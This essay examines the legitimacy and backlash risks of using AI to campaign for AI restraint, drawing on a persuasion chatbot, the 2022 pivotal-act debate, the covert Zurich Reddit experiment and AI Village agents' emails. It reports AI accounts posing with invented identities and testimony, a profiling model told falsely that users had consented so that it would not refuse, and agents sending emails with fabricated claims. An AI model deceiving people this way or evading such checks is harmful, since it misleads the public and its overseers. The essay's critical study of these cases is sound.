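# Legitimacy and backlash risks of AI-powered campaigns for AI restraint

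## What an AI-powered campaign for AI restraint is, and what it is accused of

A restraint campaign is organized advocacy for slowing, regulating, pausing or banning the development of advanced AI. Campaign groups brief legislators, buy adverts, hold protests and ask supporters to write letters, and AI can now do much of this work. AI-scaled advocacy uses AI to write, personalize or deliver more messages than human staff could. Whether a restraint campaign may fairly use AI this way is a separate question from whether the public would punish the cause for it.

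One small working example is a chatbot that argues with people who doubt that AI could kill everyone. Mikhail Samin announced it in October 2025 in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Adverts and posts send people to a website that asks for their age, profession and objection, and the chatbot tailors its reply to their answers. According to the project's page on Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, the chatbot works from 290,000 tokens of background on AI safety (a token is a word or part of one), and adverts explaining the danger cost about $0.10 a click. Samin estimated there that $700 would bring seven thousand people to an explanation of the risk, which is far less than any volunteer group would need to answer that many people individually.

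The evidence that the chatbot persuades is thin. After a reply, it asks users to rate how helpful the message was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind". At launch, Samin had 24 ratings, with an average of 4.46 out of 10. AIGSI and AISGF, the paired organizations behind the project, present such ratings on their fundraising page as evidence that users moved "nearly halfway" to a changed mind. But nobody measured what those users believed beforehand, and Samin conceded that people who rate replies may differ from those who don't.

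### From drafting help to invented people

Campaigns can use AI in much milder ways than this, and in worse ones. The mild uses include help with research and drafting, where a person checks the text and signs it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, ends with an acknowledgment that Anthropic's model Claude assisted with the manuscript. This use is hard to object to, because the authors answer for every sentence and disclosed Claude's help.

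Adverts made of synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI generated wholly or largely) go a step further. The Republican Party's Senate campaign arm made one in which a computer-generated James Talarico, a Democratic politician, recites posts that the real Talarico wrote years ago. It carried a label, but The Express Tribune (2026) described the words "AI-generated" as easy to miss, in a lower corner of the screen. Restraint advocates have used synthetic images too, though differently. A news story reposted as TelecomLive's *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz* describes an advert for AI regulation that opens with AI-generated women and AI-generated headlines, apparently as specimens of the scams it warns about. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.)

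Disclosure labels can tell the audience that AI made a message or who paid for it, and a campaign can disclose one without the other. WIRED (2026) found two parenting influencers who had marked their videos praising American AI as advertisements without naming the client, a pro-industry campaign called Build American AI. Viewers had no way to tell who had paid for the videos, which is a separate issue from whether AI made them.

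Other tools write a supporter's letter. Restraint groups already use simple versions that don't require AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* form takes a supporter's details, finds the right members of Congress, composes a message that the supporter may edit, and sends it. The environmental group Food & Water Watch supplies a finished letter, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, with blanks for name and address. Resistbot's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!* lets people sign an open letter to the Senate by text message. A congressional office that receives four hundred identical letters can tell that they came from a template. A language model could word every letter differently and give each one a personal-sounding reason. The sender would still be real and would still agree with the letter, but would not have made the effort it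 seemed to show. *Puppets or partners?*, a February 2026 paper on governing "cyborg propaganda", takes its title from roughly this difficulty.

There is also a democratic case for these tools, because they can help people who write English badly to be heard, which is as much their right as anyone's. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in government agencies, warns that synthetic comments are already flooding public consultations, but argues against excluding AI-assisted comments entirely, for reasons of fairness and accessibility. It proposes that agencies identify machine-written text and weight it accordingly.

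Chatbots that argue one to one are more intrusive, because they adapt to each objection. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, expected this to matter a great deal for politics, because door-to-door canvassing is costly and needs volunteers, while automated personalized persuasion could need almost no people. Current chatbots are still clumsy at it. A developer at AISafety.info, which runs a similar chatbot, commented on the LessWrong version of *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* that such bots tend either to flatter the user or to cling to their own view. Samin replied that his also sometimes drifts into flattery in long conversations.

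Persona accounts are the most intrusive use. Each one poses as a private individual who does not exist, while software or staff run it. Used in large numbers, they amount to astroturfing, which makes an organized or paid campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary people. *When Detection Fails* (2025) points out that the opinion in an astroturfed post need not be false, because the deception is about how many people hold it. The same study found that models fine-tuned on human-written posts produce text closer to human writing than base models do, which makes astroturfing harder to detect. Older networks of fake accounts needed people to run them, which raised their cost and limited how fast they could work and change tactics. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) argues that AI removes these constraints.

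### Who campaigns for restraint, and for what

Restraint groups do not all want the same thing, so a use of AI that would embarrass one might be consistent with another's goals.

ControlAI seeks a global prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. It does not seek limits on AI in general, and it does not support moratoriums on data centers because these would not address the risk of extinction. PauseAI, a protest and lobbying movement with groups in more than 15 countries, wants an earlier halt. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe its public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding treaty. PauseAI's (2024) detailed proposal would stop the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, until developers can build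 them safely and under democratic control. It exempts narrow systems such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis. PauseAI says in its FAQ that it does not want to ban all AI and that most of its people consider themselves techno-optimists.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, helped to launch *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration would forbid developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for it. It also demands clear labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and says that AI should identify itself as artificial. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced adverts costing up to $8 million. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's chief executive, called them "pro-human" rather than "anti-tech".

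Two other organizations ask for regulation but not a general halt. Encode, which calls itself "pro-human pro-AI", helped to pass state laws in California, New York and Illinois that require large developers to disclose their safety practices, report serious incidents or submit to outside audits. It opposes federal moves to override such laws without a robust national standard, according to its *Our values and priorities*. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Public First Action pursues safety, transparency and stronger oversight through elections, with one PAC for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both. Its early adverts backed a children's online safety bill and a senator who wants to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). Anthropic, a leading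 AI developer, gave the group $20 million.

By late 2026, some of these demands had become bills. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, listed as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493 in Food & Water Watch's *Congress* petition, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal regulator is running. A milder bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. ControlAI supplied the material for 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a script for people calling their representative.

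### Two senses of legitimacy

A campaign method has normative legitimacy if democratic standards justify using it to influence a political decision. It has perceived legitimacy if the public and officials accept it as fair. Backlash is a loss of support or trust caused by a campaign's methods rather than its demands, and it depends mostly on perceived legitimacy. AI safety writers were arguing about normative legitimacy by 2022, when some asked whether the danger from AI could justify using AI to persuade people.

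Samin's chatbot shows that a campaign can meet some democratic standards and still put people on guard. It does not pose as a human, its purpose is open, and people choose to talk to it. Yet one commenter on *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* reported that the site's obvious aim of convincing visitors had put his "guardrails" up, and suggested that it open by showing interest in the visitor's own opinion. Samin declined, partly because presenting the site that way would be misleading. He kept the more honest design even though it lost some trust. A persona account would be less honest but would arouse no suspicion until someone exposed it.

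Public trust in AI-generated political content is already low. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a March 2026 Marist University survey in which 85 percent of Americans expected such content to spread misinformation about the midterm elections. The question did not concern restraint groups, or messages that are accurate and labeled. But a restraint group that labels its synthetic adverts is telling that same public that they are AI-generated.

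### The charges

Critics of AI-scaled advocacy for restraint can bring five charges against it.

One accusation is that these campaigns fake popular support. Da Rui and Fournes argue that this would do real damage because representatives judge mass letters less by their prose than by their volume and the commitment they signify. A voter who took the trouble to write will remember the issue at the next election, but a letter is weaker evidence of commitment if a machine did the work. They also defend tools that let supporters register genuine concern in a minute, so they need to distinguish making a real opinion easy to express from manufacturing the look of effort. Volume may also achieve less than campaigners hope. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* estimates that more than 10,000 emails from British supporters won over roughly five to ten parliamentarians, or about one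 for every thousand or two thousand emails.

Hiding that a machine wrote a message is a separate complaint, since it can apply to just one message from one real person. The reader believes that a human chose the words and judges their sincerity on that basis.

The charge of unequal access is that once everybody uses these tools, the side with more resources gains most. Burtell and Woodside predicted that AI would shift persuasive power toward those with money, data and technical expertise, and restraint groups have less of all three than the companies they oppose. A commenter on Samin's chatbot said that if debate bots decide the argument, the side with billions of dollars will win.

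The charge of hypocrisy depends, more than the other charges do, on what a group has asked for. ControlAI could use a letter-writing model without contradicting itself, because no present model is the superintelligence it wants to prohibit. PauseAI is more exposed because the best models of 2026 are far more powerful than GPT-4, and a campaign that used them would rely on systems whose training PauseAI wanted to stop. The Future of Life Institute wants to require labels on synthetic messages, so it would break its own proposed rule if it sent one without a label. Even a labeled message might look odd beside its adverts, which tell viewers that "the most important intelligence is human", as Combs reported in *Protect what's human*.

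Last, a campaign may give its opponents a method to copy or a scandal to publicize. Ian Turner raised the first risk under Samin's post, asking whether one could equally "automate persuasion about the dangers of vaccines". Samin answered that the chatbot's strength depends on its arguments being right, but admitted that someone could alter the prompt to argue for anything, so he shares it only with a few allied organizations. A scandal can arise without bad intent. Within twelve hours of the announcement, a user called titotal reported that the chatbot had cited a survey figure of 69 percent and a passage that do not appear in the paper it named, and called it a "lying propaganda bot". Samin replied that such errors are rare, that the site warns of invented links, and that the bot had said in the same conversation that most researchers do not share its view. Even if all of that is true, a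 hostile newspaper could still use the incident against the campaign.

### Why other causes supply much of the evidence

There are few documented cases of restraint groups using AI to scale up their advocacy, and an exchange on a forum is a poor guide to how a legislature or a national audience would react. Cases from party politics, industry lobbying and foreign influence operations provide some of the missing evidence. Their relevance to restraint campaigns depends on who ran the campaign, whether the audience knew it used AI, whether it impersonated anyone, and who exposed it.

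Each of these can change the result. People may forgive a volunteer group for something they would resent from a foreign government, or they may hold the group to a higher standard because it claims the moral high ground. Impersonation also gives the person impersonated a grievance. A campaign that discloses its use of AI can explain it before anyone is angry, while one exposed by a journalist or an opponent also has to explain the concealment. The Talarico advert is useful evidence about small labels but weak evidence about restraint adverts in general, because much of the offense comes from showing a real opponent's face. The influencer posts that WIRED exposed are relevant to hidden payment but hardly to machine authorship.

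## The 2022 dispute over whether the danger justifies persuasion by AI

In the spring and summer of 2022, AI safety writers on the forum LessWrong argued about what actions are justified to prevent a catastrophe when governments seem unwilling to do so. They mostly discussed sabotaging computer hardware, but mass persuasion by AI came up several times. None of them had seen ChatGPT or GPT-4, so they were reasoning about tools that did not yet exist.

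### Pivotal acts and the Twitter remark

A pivotal act is a single large action that prevents anyone from building a catastrophic AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the world needed one. He expected that two years after the leading developer could build an artificial general intelligence (AGI) able to destroy the world, five others could do the same. If the leader built only a weak, harmless system, one of the others would later build a dangerous one. The leader would therefore have to use its AGI to stop everyone else while few rivals had one. Yudkowsky's usual example was "burn all GPUs", meaning destroy the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he did not advocate this, but used it as a mild overestimate of the power required because he thought the public would find every real candidate he knew of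 unacceptable.

The essay uses persuasion as an example of something too weak. Yudkowsky imagined "setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter" to improve public reasoning by giving scientifically literate arguments about everything. He wrote that this would "be cool" but would not stop Facebook's AI lab from destroying the world six months later.

Yudkowsky objected that the plan was too weak. He treated the Twitter bot as a respectable idea and did not discuss whether users should know that a machine was arguing with them, so this passage does not show whether he would support covert persuasion. The bot also was not meant to promote a particular law. A restraint campaign would use the same tool to promote legislation, and a law might stop a lab where better public debate would not. Yudkowsky accepted that a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software would remove the deadline, but he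 did not think people could simply decide not to build AGI.

Even a scientifically literate bot raises a question of legitimacy. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, the philosopher Robin McKenna considers AI that offers people genuine reasons for conclusions its operators believe. McKenna still worries that whoever can afford to produce such arguments in bulk may come to dominate the supply of arguments a society uses in political debate. On this view, posting accurate claims about AI risk in large numbers could be objectionable because of who controls the posts.

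It is also doubtful that persuasion could count as a pivotal act. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* defends a narrow definition that excludes anything that is only one useful input among many. For example, a machine that could report which mathematical statements are provable would not qualify, because it would advance mathematics, which can help safety research, but would not decide the outcome by itself. A persuasion campaign is much like this machine, since legislators must still pass a law, officials must enforce it and other countries must cooperate. Anyone who excuses deception on the ground that it would save the world has to show that it would do more than contribute to that outcome.

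### Critch's objection to the intention itself

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had criticized the whole approach two months before Yudkowsky's essay, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had heard dozens of people argue for pivotal acts, at least a dozen of them seriously. He objected to an AGI development team planning to shut down all other AGI projects by force, which he defined broadly enough to include breaking "public communication norms". His examples were hacking, tiny robots that destroy hardware, threats, and "auto-generating mass media campaigns to shut down competitor companies by legal means", which he called "social sabotage".

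That phrase describes something close to AI-scaled advocacy for restraint, and Critch put it on the list even though the shutdown itself would be legal. Later in the post he mentioned "brainwashing campaigns" alongside explosives, as methods whose effects spread much further than those of an attack on specific hardware. He did not specify which communication norms he meant. Inventing supporters would surely break them, but it is less clear that even a very large campaign would break them if it were signed and labeled.

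Critch argues that such a plan can do damage even if the team never carries it out. The team needs recruits who will take, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. These people find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which then become less willing to support the team. As the team grows, its members also begin to distrust one another, because those who share the plan may suspect that new colleagues do not. If the team gains real power, it will feel pressure to use that power before competitors can shut it down or defend themselves, and it may act rashly. People who leave take word of the plan with them. When other labs learn that this one is willing to invade their property, they grow afraid and race harder to beat it.

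Critch also thought the usual argument for pivotal acts was invalid. He accepted that AGI could cause extinction, and that someone would probably build an unsafe one if the world allowed it. But he did not think it followed that the first team to build AGI must stop everyone else by itself. Well before that point, the team could show its alarming new capabilities to influential outsiders who had doubted them, and those outsiders could help bring in regulation.

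Some of this applies to restraint campaigns. An advocacy group has no robots to send against a data center, so the fear of physical attack mostly doesn't apply. The point about recruits applies more directly. A group that ran persona accounts would need staff who were comfortable deceiving the public, and its allies would have reason to wonder what else those staff might lie about. Any of the staff could also quit and talk to a journalist. Developers might rush out their models before a ban, or respond with covert campaigns of their own. Critch offered his account as a prediction and gave no cases, so it is better read as a list of plausible dangers than as evidence of how often they occur. His scenario also involves a company attacking its competitors, so it would fit a covert campaign funded by one AI developer against the others better than one run by volunteers with no product to sell.

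Critch proposed an alternative in June 2022, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak and safe act would be enough, and took this as a reason why no single actor should attempt the whole job. He argued that many institutions could bring about the same outcome together. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of electromagnetic devices disables any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one lab imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, approved and installed parts of it. Critch did not promise that such a process would succeed, but he expected it to be safer because change would come piece by piece and because it would not require a lab full of people who think like "villains", a word he took from the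 alignment researcher John Wentworth.

Yudkowsky replied scathingly, asking who would run the world dictatorship that operated these devices, and what violence it would use on countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such plans are, whereas Critch's plan sounded milder because it was vague. This is a fair criticism of the example. Restraint campaigners could learn from it, because a worldwide ban on superintelligence would need inspections and penalties, and voters who support one should hear about them.

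Spreading a plan over many institutions does not automatically make it legitimate. Twenty organizations that each ran some fake accounts would be no more honest than one that ran them all. Critch's process is more democratic than a unilateral act when each institution can examine the proposal and refuse it. A legislature that receives thousands of letters from invented constituents can still refuse, but it would be deciding on false information.

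### The replies from Wentworth and others

Wentworth mainly objected that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act separately from the intentions that lead up to it. Wentworth agreed that those intentions cause problems, but still thought that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", or at least a hundredfold, even after allowing for how others would react.

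Wentworth was right to demand a comparison, though he did not show how he reached that figure. His claim also does little to justify covert persuasion. He rated destroying the world's chips so much easier than diplomacy because it would not require anyone's agreement. A persuasion campaign has to get voters, legislators and eventually foreign governments to act, so it faces most of the obstacles that made him pessimistic about cooperation.

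Acting without permission looks more defensible in a hypothetical case where someone could release a virus that spreads immunity to a deadly disease. Releasing it without permission looks monstrous, but people would die while everyone waited for permission. Respecting consent can therefore lead to deaths, which Critch hardly considers in his posts. But the case assumes that the virus works and does no harm, and the people who haven't given permission would want to check both assumptions.

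Another participant in the *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* thread asked what a team was supposed to do after melting the world's GPUs, since every government would now be its enemy. A commenter replied that a pivotal act need not anger governments, and that "AGI-driven propaganda, for instance, might avoid that." The commenter added that this was not meant as a realistic suggestion, only to show how wide the range of possible acts was. The questioner objected that a team with propaganda this powerful would in effect have become a world government.

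This reply points to the democratic problem, since governments might stay calm because they had not noticed the propaganda, not because they accepted it. A cabinet that discovered a private group had secretly steered its voters could well regard this as an attack. Someone else in the discussion doubted, on practical grounds, that a media campaign in the United States could shut down state-sponsored AI research in China.

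Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether open politics could ever work. The test case was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Wentworth observed that the world had not banned it, despite plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening demonstrations. He considered it an easier case than AI, because people already know why plagues are bad and no giant industry depends on the research. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned before proposing anything harder. Critch replied that he might even bet on Yudkowsky's side, but saw no use in giving up on mainstream institutions.

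Several people pointed out that one analogy is weak support for such a broad conclusion. Governments may see little threat to themselves in gain-of-function research, and the United States had already restricted sales of AI chips to China, which has no obvious parallel in virology. About a year later, Wentworth conceded that he should lose "at least some Bayes points", meaning events had counted somewhat against his forecast. There was still no ban on advancing AI and he did not expect one, but the world had moved slightly closer to governments stopping such work.

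### Whether an emergency excuses deception

The more general argument behind these exchanges is that if AI may kill everyone, objections about consent and transparency seem petty, and campaigners should use whatever persuades. This justifies covert AI persuasion only if the danger is real, honest means fail, covert means work, and exposure does less harm than inaction.

The danger is the easiest of these to defend, because people who build the systems also believe in it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes an insider who thinks Anthropic is trying its best but says "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". (Alignment means getting an AI to reliably pursue the goals its developers intend.) The article also describes a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the race can safely go. A campaigner could still be wrong about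 how likely a catastrophe is, or about whether the proposed law would prevent it. A ban that covers only one country, or that leaves the dangerous research alone, might save nobody. And when reasonable people disagree about a risk, being confident does not give a campaigner the authority to settle the matter for them. In a democracy, an official usually declares emergency measures openly and a court or legislature can end them, but nobody can review a secret campaign in this way.

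The evidence that honest methods fail is mixed. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, considers the governance of advanced AI too dependent on voluntary restraint, and notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal regime that requires review before release, outside audits or incident reports. But slow progress is easy to mistake for failure. *Why aren't we mandating nucleic acid screening yet?* follows a bill to make companies check orders for synthetic DNA, a rule that even the DNA industry had asked for. An open letter seemed to speed the bill up. Two months later the bill was still in committee, although it was practically certain to pass eventually. This will hardly reassure someone who expects superintelligence within a year or two. But the letter's honesty did not cause the delay, and a faked letter would not have avoided it.

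People who distrust the cooperative route sometimes say that it does not exist. *AI Safety Endgame Stories* favored cooperation over seeking power and called the pivotal act framing particularly dangerous. One reader replied that cooperation was at least partly a "fabricated option", one that people believe in because they badly want it to exist. That may be true of a worldwide treaty, but it is harder to say of honest persuasion by AI. A campaign can run a chatbot that identifies itself as AI, as Samin's does, or help real supporters write letters and disclose the help. Even if volunteers with leaflets have failed, campaigners would have to try these methods before they could say that only deception was left.

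On whether covert persuasion works, McKenna points out that political persuasion usually has small effects and that people are alert to signs that someone is untrustworthy. The studies McKenna relies on tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, and newer models may well persuade better. But this argument depends on how much concealment adds to the effect. If a model's arguments about AI risk are good, they should stay mostly as persuasive when labeled as AI-generated. Concealment adds to the effect by winning over people who would have discounted the message had they known its source, or legislators who believe in public support that does not exist. That gain could be large, but it is much smaller than the total effect of AI persuasion, which enthusiasts tend to have in mind.

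The claim that exposure costs less than inaction makes the wrong comparison, because the alternative to a covert campaign is usually an honest one. Let *h* be the chance that an honest campaign wins an adequate law in time. Let *s* be the chance that a covert campaign wins one if nobody exposes it, *e* its chance if somebody does, and *q* the probability of exposure. The covert campaign has the better chance only if

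(1 − *q*)*s* + *qe* > *h*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the honest campaign has a 10 percent chance of securing a good law, while the covert one has a 15 percent chance if it stays hidden and 2 percent if it is exposed. At even odds of exposure, the covert campaign succeeds 8.5 percent of the time and is the worse choice. It does better than the honest campaign only if the probability of exposure is below about 38 percent. The number of lives at stake doesn't change this comparison, since both campaigns are trying to prevent the same catastrophe. If deception lowers the chance of a good law, higher stakes make it a worse idea. Higher stakes can help justify deception only if it raises that chance, and someone could then weigh the gain against the wrong of deceiving people.

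Any estimate of the harm from exposure should include everyone who could be hurt if the secret came out. Groups that had no part in the deception would have to explain it to reporters, and officials might start to doubt genuine letters. The people who planned the campaign would be taking this risk for the whole movement, probably without asking its other members.

Opponents can use the same argument. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer can say that every month of delay kills people, as in the example of the immunity virus. Someone else may think a pause would give a dictatorship permanent control of the world. Both could conclude that the stakes justify inventing constituents who demand faster development. A restraint campaigner will answer, as Samin did, that what matters is whose arguments are right. That defense is at least possible for a chatbot that gives reasons, because the user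 can check them. It does not work for fake constituents, because they look equally impressive whichever side invents them, and the AI companies could afford more of them.

### How long a law won by deception would last

A law restraining AI would have to survive elections, lawsuits and yearly budgets for as long as anyone could build a dangerous system, whereas destroying a chip is permanent. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that if powerful actors merely hold back, they only postpone the deadline. A two-year ban would therefore be worth having mainly if researchers used the time to make AI safe.

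A law's chance of surviving the campaign's exposure would depend on what the campaign had lied about. If voters had read accurate arguments without knowing that a model wrote them, many might be annoyed to find out but still agree with the arguments. False evidence would do more damage, since people would have to reconsider what they believed about the danger. Invented supporters would probably do the most damage. A legislator who voted for a ban out of fear of angry constituents would learn that fewer of them were angry than it had seemed, and could drop the ban with little political risk.

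One reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* suggested that any realistic plan needs both technical and political ability, and that having less of one means needing more of the other. Campaigns that use fake supporters try to get around this by using technical ability to imitate political support. The imitation may be enough to win a vote, but real people will have to defend the law when the companies it restricts lobby against it. Those companies would also have the money and motive to investigate how it passed.

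Repeal would not be certain, because it also needs a majority, and the slow legislative process that frustrates campaigners makes existing laws harder to undo. By then, an agency might be running and some companies might have got used to the rules. But even openly adopted restraint can be short-lived. The US government, for example, stopped funding some gain-of-function research but resumed after three years. If Congress repealed an AI law because its support had been faked, campaigners would have to ask the same legislators for a new one, and those legislators would examine their next letters much more closely.

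## AI messages sent without consent: the Reddit experiment and the AI Village emails

The writers of 2022 had to guess how people would react to persuasion by AI. Two later cases give some evidence about how people react when AI systems write to them without their consent. In the winter of 2024 to 2025, researchers hid AI accounts among the users of a Reddit debating forum. At the end of 2025, AI agents run by a nonprofit sent strangers thank-you emails labeled as coming from AI. Neither project campaigned for AI restraint or any other AI policy, but both had to change course when the people they contacted found out or complained.

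### A hidden experiment on a debating forum

r/changemyview is a forum with almost four million users on Reddit, a site whose discussion groups have volunteer moderators. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing can award it a "delta", a public sign that it changed their view. The forum bans bots and undisclosed AI-generated comments.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without telling anyone. The researchers, who kept their names private, described their method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software skipped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalization condition, a separate model first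 inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the team used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it had further trained on past replies that won deltas. The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, another model chose the best through a knockout tournament, and the software published the winner after at least ten minutes.

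The team started with 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else, as Ho reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The other 13 kept posting, together making roughly 10 to 15 comments a day, which the researchers called negligible compared with the forum's daily average of 7,000. The moderators counted about 1,700 bot comments in all.

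Many of these comments used invented identities and experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one in which an account claims to have been a victim of statutory rape at 15. Another account criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of them. About 43 percent claimed a personal identity, such as a profession, a nationality or the experience of surviving abuse. About 65 percent appealed to personal experience, which software does not have. The exact shares are uncertain because Jaidka and Ahmed checked only 100 of the model's identity labels by hand. But even if the true shares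 were half as large, these accounts would have routinely used false testimony in their arguments.

The researchers also lied to the model they used to profile users. Its instructions, printed in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, said that the users had "provided informed consent" and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy. The team presumably wrote this to stop the model from refusing.

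### What the persuasion rates show

According to the draft, personalized replies won a delta 18 percent of the time, generic replies 17 percent and community-aligned replies 9 percent. These rates were three to six times the 3 percent rate for human commenters. The personalized replies also outperformed 99 percent of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and 98 percent of those who had already earned 30 deltas.

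These rates cover only 478 posts. The team replied to 1,061 but excluded those that were later deleted, which were less likely to have produced a delta. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of about 8 percent. This is still well above the human rate, though that rate might also change if calculated on the same basis. A delta is also a weak measure of persuasion, because it records what a poster chose to acknowledge that day, and the researchers did not check whether the new opinion lasted.

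A restraint group should be especially careful about using these numbers to predict how well its own chatbot would persuade people. The Reddit accounts could claim whatever experience suited the argument, and they wrote for people who had asked to hear the other side. An honest chatbot that addressed people who had not asked might do much worse. The experiment also did not separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of falsely claiming to be a survivor or counselor.

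The profiling seems to have achieved very little. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the gap between the personalized and generic replies would be about two deltas, which could easily be chance. Larger experiments point the same way. *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (Petrova, 2025) describes two studies, in *Science* and *Nature*, in which chatbots shifted political views by supplying large amounts of information, some of it false, rather than by tailoring arguments to the person. A campaign that inferred its readers' ethnicity and politics would therefore intrude on their privacy for a benefit that may not exist.

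### How users found out, and what followed

The researchers wrote that no user ever raised a suspicion that the accounts were AI. Tom Bartlett, who covered the case for *The Atlantic*, told NPR (2025) that he didn't think anyone would have known if the team had not come forward. That suggests a covert campaign on a forum could stay hidden from users for months. The platform could still detect it, since Reddit had blocked most of the accounts almost at once. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why Reddit, if it could detect the accounts during the study, waited for the moderators to complain before banning them.

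The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's users on 26 April. In their announcement, the moderators called it "an unauthorized experiment", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). They said they would have refused permission if asked. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication, arguing that a published paper would encourage others to experiment on online communities without consent. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it.

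At first the university mostly defended the project. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but in a reply quoted by the moderators it called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", announced formal legal demands and said that Reddit had banned all the accounts. Within days the researchers decided not to publish, and the university promised stricter reviews and prior consultation with online communities.

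An argument about responsibility followed. The researchers had written in their draft that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had found the study "exceptionally challenging" and had advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university also held the researchers responsible because the lead researcher had left its staff before the study began. By then the team had issued a second, fuller apology, and Zurich's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling of users. An organization that lends its name to someone else's covert outreach could, like the university, have to explain in public what it had agreed to.

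### Thank-you notes from the AI Village

The AI Village is a public experiment by Sage, a nonprofit loosely affiliated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Since April 2025, Sage has given a group of AI agents their own computers, a shared chat and open-ended goals. The agents' original goal was to raise money for charity. By September they had raised $1,984, according to Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*.

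The agents caused problems with email before the incident that made them famous. Over two weeks in 2025, several Claude models tried to send about 300 messages to charities and games journalists. They were first promoting a benefits eligibility checker, which they had built under the goal of reducing global poverty, and later a daily puzzle game. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that most of the messages contained false statements. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anyone.

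Tekofsky traces one false claim to the agents' exchange with Heifer International, the only charity that answered. Heifer turned the agents down twice, but one agent told the others that the charity had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Over the next few dozen emails, this became a claim that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. The agents also promoted the puzzle game with invented classroom users, testimonials and audience figures. Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive in the agents' recorded reasoning. All seven emails written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were truthful.

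On 25 December 2025, Sage set the agents the goal of doing "random acts of kindness". One of them, running on Claude Opus 4.5, decided to thank famous programmers. It found an email address for Rob Pike with a trick that reveals addresses in public code records. Pike co-created the programming language Go and UTF-8, the most widely used text encoding. The message praised his career at length. It showed the model's name as the sender and ended with a notice that Pike was interacting with an AI system.

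Pike posted the email online with a string of obscenities and wrote, "I can't remember the last time I was this angry." According to the AI Village's own summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents had sent "hundreds of unsolicited emails" and drawn complaints from two other well-known programmers, Guido van Rossum and Dan Abramov.

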